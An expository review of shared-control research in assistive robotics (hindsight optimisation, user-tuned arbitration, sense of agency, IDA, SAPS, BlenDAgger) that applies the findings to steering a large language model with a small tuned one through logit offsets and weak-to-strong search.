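Suppose the push towards the left cup is 3 units left and 4 forward, and the push towards the right cup is 3 right and 4 forward. If both cups are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel and the robot adds 4 units forward. A robot that waits until it is confident about one cup would add nothing. If the hand is level with the cups and halfway between them, the two pushes cancel completely. From that position, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the robot would add 40% of a full push towards the likelier cup.

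When there are several ways to reach the same goal, the method uses the cost of the lowest-cost one instead of averaging them. An object may have many possible grasps, 16 in one of the paper's examples, and averaging could aim the hand at a point between two good ones. The cost used in the study ignored obstacles, however, so the study did not test whether the method solves Trautman's problem of passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

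### Faster assistance that users did not prefer

Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimisation with ten people who had experience with robots but had never used this system. The participants used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They each grasped every object once with hindsight optimisation and once with a linear blend like Dragan and Srinivasa's. Both systems predicted the user's goal the same way and differed only in how they helped.

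Participants grasped the objects faster with hindsight optimisation (p = .006) and used less joystick input (p = .021). They recognised that it was faster but leaned towards the blend. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the blend) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), where 4 is neutral. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave the blend 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that people preferred the blend, but they did not clearly prefer the faster system either.

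The participants' comments suggest that control was the reason. They reported feeling more in control with the blend. The difference was smaller when they rated whether the robot did what they wanted, so some of them apparently agreed with its movements but disliked not controlling them themselves. One participant said that hindsight optimisation became faster with practice but still seemed to have a mind of its own. The robot could move without any input, because its push towards the goals did not depend on the joystick.

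People also used the two systems differently. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. One participant never used the joystick for one direction, in which the robot was already moving towards every object. Participants who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot's movements. One who did so still finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with the blend.

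Aronson and Short (2024) studied this kind of adaptation in two experiments, one of them a computer game where participants steered a ball to pop bubbles. Adaptation makes short studies hard to interpret. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked hindsight optimisation at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, so three grasps with each system may not be enough to show which one people would choose after a month.

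In the 2017 follow-up, which included the feeding task with the fork, hindsight optimisation again reached goals faster and with less input than an assistant that waited until it was confident. The follow-up also tested a robot that worked beside a person rather than under their control. There, hindsight optimisation reduced people's waiting time and the number of collisions with the robot.

The 2015 study did not measure how fast participants were without assistance, or how fast the robot would have been if it had known the goal. It therefore shows that one form of assistance was faster than another, but not that either was better than the person or the robot alone.

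### Letting users choose the weight

If people value control as well as speed, designers could let them set w themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. The participants used a joystick to move a robot arm into position to grasp an object or to scoop from a bowl.

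Three settings determined how w changed with the robot's confidence. The user had full control up to a certain confidence level. Above that level, w fell linearly to a minimum at a second, higher level. Participants could change both levels and the minimum by asking an operator for more or less help from the robot. They first tried the arm without assistance and with three preset amounts of assistance, then adjusted the settings until they were satisfied. This took about ten minutes on average.

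Each person did this for two tasks, giving 34 rounds. In seven rounds, the participant was slower with their chosen settings than with maximum assistance by at least one standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average. In 14 rounds, the chosen settings required more switches between the joystick's control modes. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users were not simply trying to minimise time or effort, since they had already tried the maximum setting.

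The seven slower rounds are weak evidence for this, because each average came from only about three trials. Even if the two settings were equally fast, the chosen one would look that much slower by chance in roughly a sixth to a quarter of rounds, or five to eight of the 34.

The changes between the two tasks are more convincing. Uninjured participants reduced the robot's help when they readjusted the settings for their second task (p = .006), although their performance got worse. The participants with spinal cord injuries asked for more help (p = .020) and became faster. With their chosen settings, the difference in speed between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though four injured participants are too few to show that it had disappeared. A single w for everyone would probably have given one group too much help or the other too little.

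Luo, Zolotas and colleagues (2024) let users see and edit the settings directly in *User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*. The task was the buzz wire game, in which a player guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled a real robot arm that held the loop. They could change five settings, including speed and help with judging depth, but could not give the robot full control.

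The study compared three groups of four people. One group had no assistance, another had assistance that a program adjusted after each trial, and the third adjusted the assistance themselves. Everyone played five games in each of four sessions over two weeks, with a new wire in the last session. The average times for successful games, in seconds, were:

| Group | First session | Second and third sessions | Last session, new wire |
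|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 35.8 | 29.3 | 28.5 |
| Adjusted by a program | 51.4 | 53.1 | 43.2 |
| Adjusted by the user | 38.4 | 35.0 | 25.5 |

People were significantly slower when the program adjusted their assistance than when they had none. When they adjusted it themselves, their times did not differ significantly from those without assistance (p = .81). On the new wire, the group that adjusted its own assistance had the fewest collisions, 1.45 per game, compared with 1.70 without assistance and 2.26 when the program adjusted it. Luo and colleagues found that this group had improved significantly more since the first session than the group with the program.

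That comparison has two weaknesses. The user-adjusted group had the most collisions in the first session, so it had more room to improve. The analysis also appears to treat each game as independent, although the games came from only 12 people, and this makes differences look more certain than they are. The study suggests that people can correct badly chosen assistance, but not that the corrected assistance is better than working alone. Adjusting the assistance can also hurt performance, as it did for one participant who misunderstood a setting.

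### The sense of control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measured how this sense changes with the robot's share of control. Twenty-four people used a joystick to move a robot arm to an object. In one part, the researchers set w to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling the participants. In another, the participants could change w with a dial at any time.

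Giving the robot more authority improved performance but weakened participants' sense of agency. The robot always had the correct goal, so the loss of agency cannot have come from wrong predictions. Participants also controlled the speed, except very close to the goal. Even at w = 0, when the robot alone set the direction, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick. Apparently, people can feel less in control even when a robot helps them do exactly what they want.

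One theory is that people compare what they expect to happen with what does happen, and feel less in control when the two differ. Collier and colleagues therefore propose the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement as a partial measure of agency that a robot could calculate while running. If the user pushes straight ahead and the robot's command points directly left, the arm moves 45 degrees away from the user's command at w = 0.5 and about 72 degrees away at w = 0.25.

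Other researchers measure people's sense of agency indirectly, using intentional binding. People tend to judge the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, so experimenters ask them to estimate the delay between, say, a mouse click and a tone. A smaller distortion suggests a weaker sense of agency. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) found that the distortion was strongly related to the level of automation when people supervised a simulated aircraft. It was also related to how much control they said they had.

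Users' sense of agency may not decline gradually as assistance increases. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Intentional binding, a measure of the sense of agency, was still present with mild assistance, although participants noticed the help, but it fell significantly at medium and high levels. If this also holds for robots, a designer could give some help with almost no loss of the user's sense of agency.

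However, intentional binding may not measure the same thing when one partner is a machine. In earlier research on pairs of people, leaders and followers showed similar binding even though followers reported less responsibility. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding was related to the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Asking people how much control they felt may therefore be more reliable in studies of shared control, although their answers can also reflect whether they liked the robot. Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, point out that most evaluations avoid the problem by measuring only performance.

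The sense of control also depends on who decides what the robot does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 people a video of a household robot and asked them to imagine using it in four forms. Their statistical model estimated how much less control people would feel, on a five-point scale, than if they steered the robot themselves:

| Form of the robot | Change in sense of agency |
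|---|---|
| Acts by itself after the user has taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | −1.88 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | −2.00 |

Involving another person reduced people's sense of agency more than making the robot autonomous did. People felt more in control of a robot that acted alone on their instructions than of one that a stranger steered for them.

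Yang and colleagues also described household tasks with different risks. Participants wanted more control when mistakes could be serious, such as when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. They were mostly young women at an American university who had not used the robots, so the survey shows what they expected to want. But their answers are consistent with the break-even rule. If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as the robot's help would do good, the robot should take over only if its chance of error is below about 0.1%.

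### Applying the results to two language models

The break-even rule uses only error rates and the losses from errors, so it can also apply to an aligned model and a capable one. Suppose letting the capable model write a passage gains one unit of value if the passage is good and loses 99 units if it is harmful. The aligned model should give up control only if the chance of harm is below 1%. For a mathematics problem, where a wrong answer might lose only as much as a right one gains, the threshold would be 50%.

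The robotics version of the rule assumes that the person knows the goal and would reach it eventually without the robot taking over. An aligned model may simply be wrong. The choice then depends on the cases in which only one of the two models would be right:

cede control if p(only the capable model is right) · b > p(only the aligned model is right) · c

If b and c are equal, this means choosing the model that is right more often. On GSM8K, where the small Llama model scored 25.5% alone and the large one 10.0%, that would be the small model, unless something about a problem showed that the large one was more likely to solve it. Choosing perfectly on every problem would score at most 35.5%, and only if the two models never solved the same problem.

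Fei and colleagues' combination reached 46.2%, so it must have solved problems that neither model solved alone. Comparing the models' separate error rates cannot predict this kind of gain. For such a rule to work within an answer, b and c would have to measure how the chance of a correct final answer changes when the capable model writes the next few tokens.

Task completion time corresponds roughly to the computation needed for an answer, and the amount of joystick input corresponds roughly to the intervention rate, the share of tokens at which the aligned model takes part. A low intervention rate can mean that the capable model needs little help or that the aligned model is missing mistakes. The participants who followed Dragan and Srinivasa's robot without noticing that it had taken over also had to do very little, which was harmless only because the robot happened to be right.

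Collier and colleagues' disagreement angle is analogous to the KL divergence between the aligned model's next-token distribution and the blended one, since both measure how far the outcome is from what one party proposed. A large difference may be unpleasant for a person even if the result is better, but for a pair of models it matters only through its effect on the answer.

The results on preferences and the sense of agency do not carry over in this way. Uninjured users in Gopinath and colleagues' study accepted worse performance in exchange for more control, but this is no reason to give an aligned model a higher w. A developer could therefore let the capable model write nearly every token if that produced the best and safest answers, whereas an assistive robot that took over to the same extent might be fast but unpopular with its users. The wish for more control in risky situations is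 an exception, because it also reflects how harmful mistakes would be, which matters for language models too.

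## Trials of learned assistants that decide when to step in

In most of the studies so far, a designer or user chose the formula for w by hand. Newer assistants learn when to step in, or calculate it from estimates of what the person wants and what the robot can do. Researchers have tested some with people and others only with simulated operators, called pilots.

### When the robot is unsure of the goal

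Oh and colleagues' rule gives the person more authority at decision points, where the likely goals call for different directions. Each object the person might want has its own robot policy, which proposes a direction. The program represents each proposal as a bell-shaped curve around a circle, narrower when the object seems a likelier goal, and adds the curves together. A single sharp peak means that the proposals agree or that one goal clearly leads. If there is no such peak, the program treats the moment as a decision point.

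Oh and colleagues used this test to train a neural network rather than to set w directly. The network takes in the person's command and all the proposals, and outputs the arm's movement. It loses reward for departing from the person's command at a decision point, and elsewhere for departing from the proposal for the person's true goal, which the program looks up after the attempt has ended. In a simulated task, the arm had to get round an obstacle and grasp an object. The network earned 10 points for reaching the object and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. Once trained, it did better than direct control with several simulated users.

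The method assumes that the person wants one of the objects on the robot's list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed what can go wrong when they want something else. Suppose the list contains two cups and the person reaches for a third. Their movements might have a probability of one in a million if they wanted the first cup, and one in a billion if they wanted the second. Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, so the first cup gets a probability of 99.9%, and a robot that acts on this figure takes over and heads for the wrong cup.

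Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), measures how well the likeliest goal explains the movements in absolute terms. It calculates the excess cost E, which is the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cost of the best path from the start. The confidence β and the person's weight are then

β = tk / (2(λ + E)) and w = min(1, 1/β)

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions the arm moves in, and λ is a constant. After ten steps in three dimensions, if λ + E is 3, confidence is 5 and w is 0.2. If λ + E is 20, confidence is 0.75 and the person has full control.

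Zurek and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated arm, using an efficient path to a goal the arm did not know. A rule based on goal probabilities cut the weight on the person's input to 0, while CASA left it at 1. Dragan and Srinivasa's distance rule also took over when an expert steered towards the unknown goal, because the path passed near a known one. After demonstrations of the new task, the robot added it to the tasks it knew and began to help. In a study with non-experts, CASA outperformed earlier methods on unfamiliar tasks and still performed well on a familiar one.

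With CASA, the robot may withdraw its help from the unskilled users who need it most, because someone who steers badly towards a known goal also strays from the efficient path.

### Fewer interventions or better ones

Designers can also train an assistant by deducting reward each time it steps in. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind by Tan and colleagues. The assistant should correct a mistake only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so raising the penalty reduces the number of interventions but lets more small mistakes through. Tan and colleagues showed that an optimiser can choose the penalty, but their training requires access to the policy of the person the assistant will help.

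McMahan and colleagues object that a copilot should avoid only unnecessary interventions. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), replaces the pilot's action only if the copilot's action has a higher expected return for every possible goal. Suppose a pilot is landing a spacecraft with nine possible landing zones. Drifting left is useful for reaching the zones on the left, so the copilot doesn't intervene, even if the pilot wants to land on the right. Firing an engine that would flip the craft is bad for all nine zones, so the copilot steps in. This is a strict version of the break-even rule, since the copilot can't intervene if the pilot's action is better for even one goal.

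The copilot comes from *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It adds random noise to the pilot's action, then removes the noise with a model trained on expert actions. The result is usually close to the pilot's action but more like an expert's. In the standard arrangement the program always executes this corrected action, whereas IDA first compares it with the pilot's. For this comparison, McMahan and colleagues trained an expert program that knew the goal, and used its estimates of how good each action was.

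They tested both arrangements in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation. The simulated pilots were copies of the expert with occasional errors: a noisy pilot sometimes acted at random, and a laggy one sometimes repeated its last action. Eight people also flew 90 landings in each mode without knowing which one was active. The shares of successful landings were:

| Arrangement | Expert program | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot | People |
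|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 100% | 21% | 61% | 14.0% |
| Copilot always active | 93.3% | 75% | 92% | 68.2% |
| IDA | 100% | 83% | 100% | 91.7% |

The constant copilot's one advantage was that people crashed less often, in 3.6% of landings compared with 8.2% with IDA. But they ran out of time in 13.8% of attempts and landed outside the target zone in another 14.4%, while both outcomes almost never happened with IDA.

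McMahan and colleagues also compared their IDA rule with Tan and colleagues' penalty on interventions, using a simpler neural network as the copilot in both cases. With the noisy pilot, 58% of landings succeeded under the penalty and 83% under IDA. With the laggy pilot, the rates were 76% and 96%, and even a constant copilot reached 85%. Reducing the number of interventions is therefore a poor aim in itself.

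IDA also comes with a proof that it should do at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot alone when the pilot chooses nearly the worst actions. The proof of the second claim has a gap because it assumes that whenever the copilot stays out, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. The rule ensures this for only one goal, which may not be the pilot's. Unlike the switching rules from game theory, the proof also sets no penalty for changing control, although IDA makes a new decision at every time step.

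### SAPS: steering a general robot policy

In IDA, the person acts by default and the copilot steps in. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reversed these roles. The robot used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a general policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5 has learned many skills, but it often fails when an object is in an unfamiliar place or the instruction changes, and may stall or carry out the wrong task.

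The model has full control while the joystick is still, so w is 0. When the person moves the joystick, one of three arbitration rules sets w:

- **Takeover:** w is 1.
- **Equal blending:** w is 0.5.
- **Agreement:** w is 1/(1 + e^(6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the person's command and the model's.

Under the agreement rule, a person gets about 5% of the authority when they push at 60 degrees to the model's movement, half at 90 degrees, and about 95% at 120 degrees. They can therefore refine a good movement only slightly, but can easily reverse a bad one.

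Fourteen people tried two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the real arm through a webcam. The results were:

| | Simulation: success | Simulation: time person was active | Real arm: success | Real arm: time person was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 100% | 34.5% | 100% |
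| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 46.5% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 42.9% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone, who was the better of the two parties. In simulation, only the agreement rule did. Equal blending may have failed there because one task required the person to push directly against the model for a long time, which at w = 0.5 can produce the standstill that Dragan and Srinivasa analysed.

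On the real arm, choosing perfectly whether the person or the model should make each attempt alone would give a success rate of at most 42.8%. Takeover reached 77.4%, so the pair must have completed tasks that neither could complete alone. Fei and colleagues' pair of language models also did better on GSM8K than choosing perfectly between the two models would.

Like the language-model methods, SAPS starts with a capable general policy that fails outside the conditions of its training. A base language model can do arithmetic but has not learned to answer questions reliably, and π0.5 can pick up a cup but may reach for the place where cups usually stand. All of these methods change the policy's outputs but not its weights. A brief correction can also put the policy in a situation from which it continues well by itself, as "So, let's" did in the basketball problem.

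The main difference is who or what decides when to step in. A person can see that the arm is going to the wrong cup, but a language-model system needs a gate to detect the equivalent mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also fail when the policy is confidently wrong, because it doesn't estimate uncertainty or danger. They add that equal blending and the agreement rule can fail on Trautman's obstacle problem.

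How much the combination helps depends on the skill of the operator and the policy. In further tests with two expert users, on ten simulated tasks with changed instructions or swapped objects, the model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time and the experts alone 98.8%. The three rules reached 92.6–97.4%, no better than the experts alone, but reduced the average time for a successful attempt from 46.0 seconds to 11.1–13.2 seconds, with the expert active in only 10.8–30.0% of steps.

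Time limits may explain part of the advantage over people working alone. Participants in the main study had 30 seconds per simulated task and 50 seconds on the real arm. In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen where tasks follow one another, tripling the time limit raised the success rate of people working alone from 47% to 87% on each task. The model was already good at this benchmark, completing all five tasks in 19 of 30 sequences on its own, and the agreement rule raised this to 23. With an older, weaker policy on single CALVIN tasks, the same rule raised success from 45% to 93%, but the person had to be active in about 80% of steps.

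Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who was an experienced robot user. SAPS made him faster in both settings, but he ranked unaided control first and found it less demanding on the real arm. None of the 13 able-bodied participants ranked unaided control first on the real arm.

### Checking whether the robot can do the task

A robot can know exactly what a person wants and still be unable to do it. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, therefore used two confidence scores. One is the probability that the robot has identified the right task. The other measures the robot's ability: the program draws four possible movements from the same vision-language-action model and checks how far apart and how jerky they are. The person's weight is

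w = 1 − σ(5(ab − 0.4) − d)

where a is confidence in the task, b is confidence in the robot's ability, d is the disagreement between the two commands, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a is 0.9, b is 0.2 and the commands agree, the person gets a weight of 0.75. Without b in the formula, they would get only 0.08.

Twelve people used each of four methods to move and stack small objects, some of them unlike those in the training data. They succeeded in 83% of attempts without help, 10% with a constant w of 0.5, 44% when w depended only on confidence in the task, and 92% when it depended on both scores. On unfamiliar objects, they succeeded in 25% of attempts with task confidence alone and 83% with both scores.

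The gap between 44% and 92% is strong evidence for taking ability into account. The improvement over unaided control is less certain, because it amounts to about four of 48 attempts and everyone did the unaided attempts first, when they had the least practice. The ability score also measures only consistency, so a model that proposes the same wrong movement four times gets a high score.

### Planning sequences and learning from blends

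Most of these rules are based on a single action, which may fit several goals. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead plans a sequence of actions consistent with what the user has recently done. Its copilot is a diffusion model trained on expert demonstrations. The model keeps the user's actions fixed and fills in the rest of the sequence, as an image model can fill in a missing part of a picture. It also starts its calculations from the user's input. Because the plan has to continue the user's actions, the copilot should be less likely to mix two incompatible plans.

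DiSCo improved performance in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. Designers still have to set how strongly the plan follows the experts, how closely it follows the user and how responsive it feels. In Wizwand's benchmark listing *Block Choice on Block Choice* (2026), the average rating of mental demand in a task with blocks was 2.75 with DiSCo, 3.23 with no copilot and 4.28 with a copilot labelled "state-based". The listing includes no sample sizes or margins of error, so these figures are only weak evidence that a copilot can make a task more mentally demanding than it is without help.

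Blending can also improve the robot's own policy. In a common training method, a person watches the robot and takes full control when it makes a mistake, and researchers then retrain the policy on the corrections. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead blended the person's corrections with the policy's actions and trained on the result. The robot keeps more authority when the two commands point the same way and the scene resembles its training data, and loses authority as the person pushes harder. When agreement and resemblance are both at their maximum, a push at 20% of full strength gives the person a w of about 0.09, a push at 50% gives 0.75, and a push at full strength gives almost 1.

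After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the policies worked alone with these success rates:

| Task | Trained on full takeovers | Trained on blended corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 5% | 12% |

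On a fifth, simpler task, both methods reached about 90%. The real-robot figures come from only 20 attempts each, so the exact gains are uncertain. One likely reason for the gains is that blended corrections stayed closer to movements the policy had already learned. They were 14% more similar to its training data, and the changes of control were 57% smoother.

Fourteen novices also finished tasks faster with blending and spent less time correcting the robot, although they did not report that blending felt smoother. Policies trained on the novices' data improved less than those trained on the researchers' corrections. The equivalent for language models would be to tune the capable model on text that the two models had written together. This would require the training that inference-time methods avoid, but the aligned model might no longer be needed afterwards.

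### Selective and constant assistance compared

Selective assistance usually did better than constant assistance in these studies. In Lunar Lander, people succeeded in 91.7% of landings with IDA and 68.2% with a copilot that was always active. Du and colleagues found a much larger difference, 92% with selective assistance and 10% with constant blending, but their constant blend was unusually restrictive. It always split authority equally, so neither the person nor the model ever had full control. Equal blending in SAPS reached 64.3% on the real arm, perhaps partly because the model regained full control whenever the person let go of the joystick. The studies used different robots, models and tasks, so the timing of control is only one possible explanation for these differences.

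An assistant that is always active is most harmful when it has not been given the goal. In one of Yoneda and colleagues' tasks, the pilot had to push a block into one of two zones. The copilot was trained on examples of both, so it could push the block into the wrong one.

BlenDAgger gives a more favourable result for a fixed weight. On the coffee task, after three rounds, policies reached 5% with full takeovers, 15% with a fixed w of 0.5 and 27% with the adaptive rule. Smith and colleagues conclude that blending itself accounts for most of the benefit. The adaptive rule mattered more for the person's control. The robot's movement took 0.20 seconds to closely match the person's command under the adaptive rule, compared with 1.15 seconds under the fixed weight.

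People can also choose when the AI acts. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians used a robot to steer instruments in a laboratory test of a procedure on blood vessels. The AI policy performed poorly alone, but when clinicians chose the sections in which it would act, they succeeded slightly more often than with direct control. The results suggest that shared control may do more to make an imperfect AI usable than to improve the clinician's own performance.

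### What simulated pilots cannot show

Simulated pilots allow thousands of trials, but their mistakes follow fixed rules. McMahan and colleagues' noisy and laggy pilots did not change their behaviour when a copilot helped them, whereas people resist, wait or learn to exploit the help. IDA's advantage over the constant copilot was 8 percentage points with both simulated pilots and 23.5 with people, so a study with simulated pilots alone would have greatly underestimated the benefit. Simulated pilots also have no preferences, so trials with them could not have shown that the man with quadriplegia would prefer the slower method.

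A language model with fixed weights resembles a simulated pilot in both respects. But the noisy pilot is still an expert most of the time and always has the right goal, while a small aligned model makes systematic mistakes that the capable model may share. A closer simulation would use a pilot that sometimes pursues the wrong goal consistently. IDA would probably do little for such a pilot, because its actions would be good for one of the possible goals and the copilot would not intervene.

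## Language-model tests that adjust every token

A small tuned model's next-token distribution reflects both its tuning and its limited knowledge, and a linear or geometric blend passes on both. The logit offset is meant to pass on only the tuning, by subtracting the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's. If both versions make the same mistake about chemistry, the subtraction cancels the mistake, and the large model's knowledge of chemistry determines the token.

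### Deriving the offset

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from a standard description of tuning. It treats tuning as a search for a model that earns a high reward but stays close to the original:

maximise: average reward − β · D(p_tuned‖p_untuned)

The reward r scores a complete answer, and β sets how strongly training penalises change. The problem has an exact solution:

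p_tuned(answer) = p_untuned(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives

log p_tuned(answer) − log p_untuned(answer) = r(answer) / β − log Z

For a given prompt, log Z is the same for every answer, so the difference between the two models' log probabilities gives the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the developers never used a reward, because one can define r as whatever makes the equation true. The empirical claim is that the same reward also improves a larger model. Adding it to that model's logits gives

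combined logit = large model's logit + (small tuned logit − small untuned logit)

Suppose the large model gives two tokens logits of 2.0 and 1.0, so the first has a probability of 73%. The small untuned model gives both tokens 1.0, and the small tuned model gives them −0.5 and 2.0. The offsets (tuned minus untuned) are −1.5 and +1.0. Adding them to the large model's logits gives 0.5 and 2.0, which lowers the first token's probability to 18%. The small tuned model alone would give it 8%, so the large model still influences the result.

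In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probabilities to two cities and a year. Tuning rules out the year but does not help the small model pick the right city. The large untuned model favours the right city but also gives the year some probability. The offset lowers the year's probability, which leaves the right city as the most likely answer.

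### Where the reasoning can fail

The method assumes that the change the small model learned from tuning also suits the large model, in contexts the large model has helped to write. This can fail because programs apply the formula one token at a time to avoid adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, as the exact version would require. The probability of an opening word then depends partly on how well the small model would continue from it, rather than on how well the large model would. If tuning taught the small model to avoid long calculations because it usually gets them wrong, the offset will make the large model less likely to attempt them too.

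The offset also has no effect on a token if tuning left its probability in the small model unchanged. A dangerous token of this kind keeps the probability the large base model gave it, however high.

Ratios of tiny probabilities are also unreliable. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the token is still very unlikely, but the offset multiplies the large model's probability for it by 100. Mitchell and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the small tuned model's own probabilities for tokens outside that model's most likely set. When the set covered 95% of the probability, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but when it covered 90% or 80%, they rose to about 0.35. The test used only a few hundred prompts, so these differences may be due to chance.

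### Early results, mostly with Llama 2

The formula predates this derivation. Liu and colleagues took it from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling features of text such as toxicity. DExperts adds the logits of an "expert" model and subtracts those of an "anti-expert".

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula, which they call emulated fine-tuning, to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. They combined small tuned models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families with base models of 65 to 180 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On average, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. The reverse combination, a small base model with an offset from a large pair, mainly improved helpfulness. This supports the premise that knowledge comes from pretraining, but GPT-4 was a questionable fact-checker. It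 agreed with human annotators on whether an answer contained an error in only 61 of 100 cases, though Mitchell and colleagues sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the 30 disagreements they examined.

Liu and colleagues, who call their version proxy-tuning, used Llama-2-7b-chat and its untuned version to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B with offset | 70B untuned | 70B with offset | 70B tuned |
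|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 83.4 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, correct | 23.0 | 26.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 57.4 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, informative and true | 81.3 | 82.0 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, the offset closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. If the gap is measured from the small tuned model's score instead, the 70B combination closed 70% of it on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. The combination still beat the better of its two component models on every benchmark except ToxiGen, where the small model already had a perfect score.

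TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. On its open questions, 92.3% of the 70B combination's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned model's, and the combination's answers were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that an offset may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

These scores are dated. Llama 2 is from 2023, and its tuned 70B model scored 51.8% on GSM8K. A tuned one-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, scored about the same in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, although that test included worked examples in the prompt.

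The offset helped less when the small model had learned a specialised skill. With a 7B code model as the tuned partner, the 70B base model reached 50.6% on DS-1000, a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow, while the code model alone scored 53.6%. On CodexEval, the combination won narrowly, by 70.7% to 68.9%. Rearranging the formula suggests why:

combined logit = small tuned logit + (large untuned logit − small untuned logit)

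The part in brackets is what extra size adds to general pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that it adds little to a model already trained heavily on code. It did help with arithmetic, where a 7B model tuned on GSM8K's training problems scored 40.6% alone and 53.9% when steering the 70B model.

A weak pair can also improve a much stronger model. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles, which then answered 37.2% of multiple-choice questions about recent events correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% alone and 56.5% with the pair's offset. The articles came from searches for the test questions, so a model trained on general news would probably help less.

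### Choosing among chunks of text

Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the same log-ratio without altering the large model's probabilities:

1. The large model writes several continuations of each current draft, all a few tokens long.
2. The small pair scores each extended draft by log p_tuned − log p_untuned, summed over all its tokens.
3. The program keeps the drafts with the highest scores and repeats the process until they are complete. It then returns the best one.

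In one example, the pair of small models has learned to prefer positive film reviews. A draft that continues with "like the fun story" scores 5.1 and one with "found it too long" scores 0.4, so only the positive draft is kept.

Scoring chunks instead of adjusting each token may avoid some conflicts between the models' plans. The large model generates each chunk from its own distribution, so an offset cannot push it onto another plan in the middle of a phrase. The small pair also scores several tokens together. In the driving problem, it can give a low score to a chunk that divides 193 kilometres by 60 miles per hour, because the chunk contains the whole inconsistency. A token-level offset has to adjust "193" before the large model has generated "60". The small pair may still give an inconsistent chunk a high score, and the plan can still change between chunks.

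But the program can choose only from what the large model writes. If a base model begins a refusal once in a million attempts, 16 samples will almost never include one. A logit offset can raise the probability of such an unlikely token. When Liu and colleagues used a small model tuned on GSM8K, over 99.7% of the combined models' answers followed that dataset's unusual format for stating the result, which only the small model had learned.

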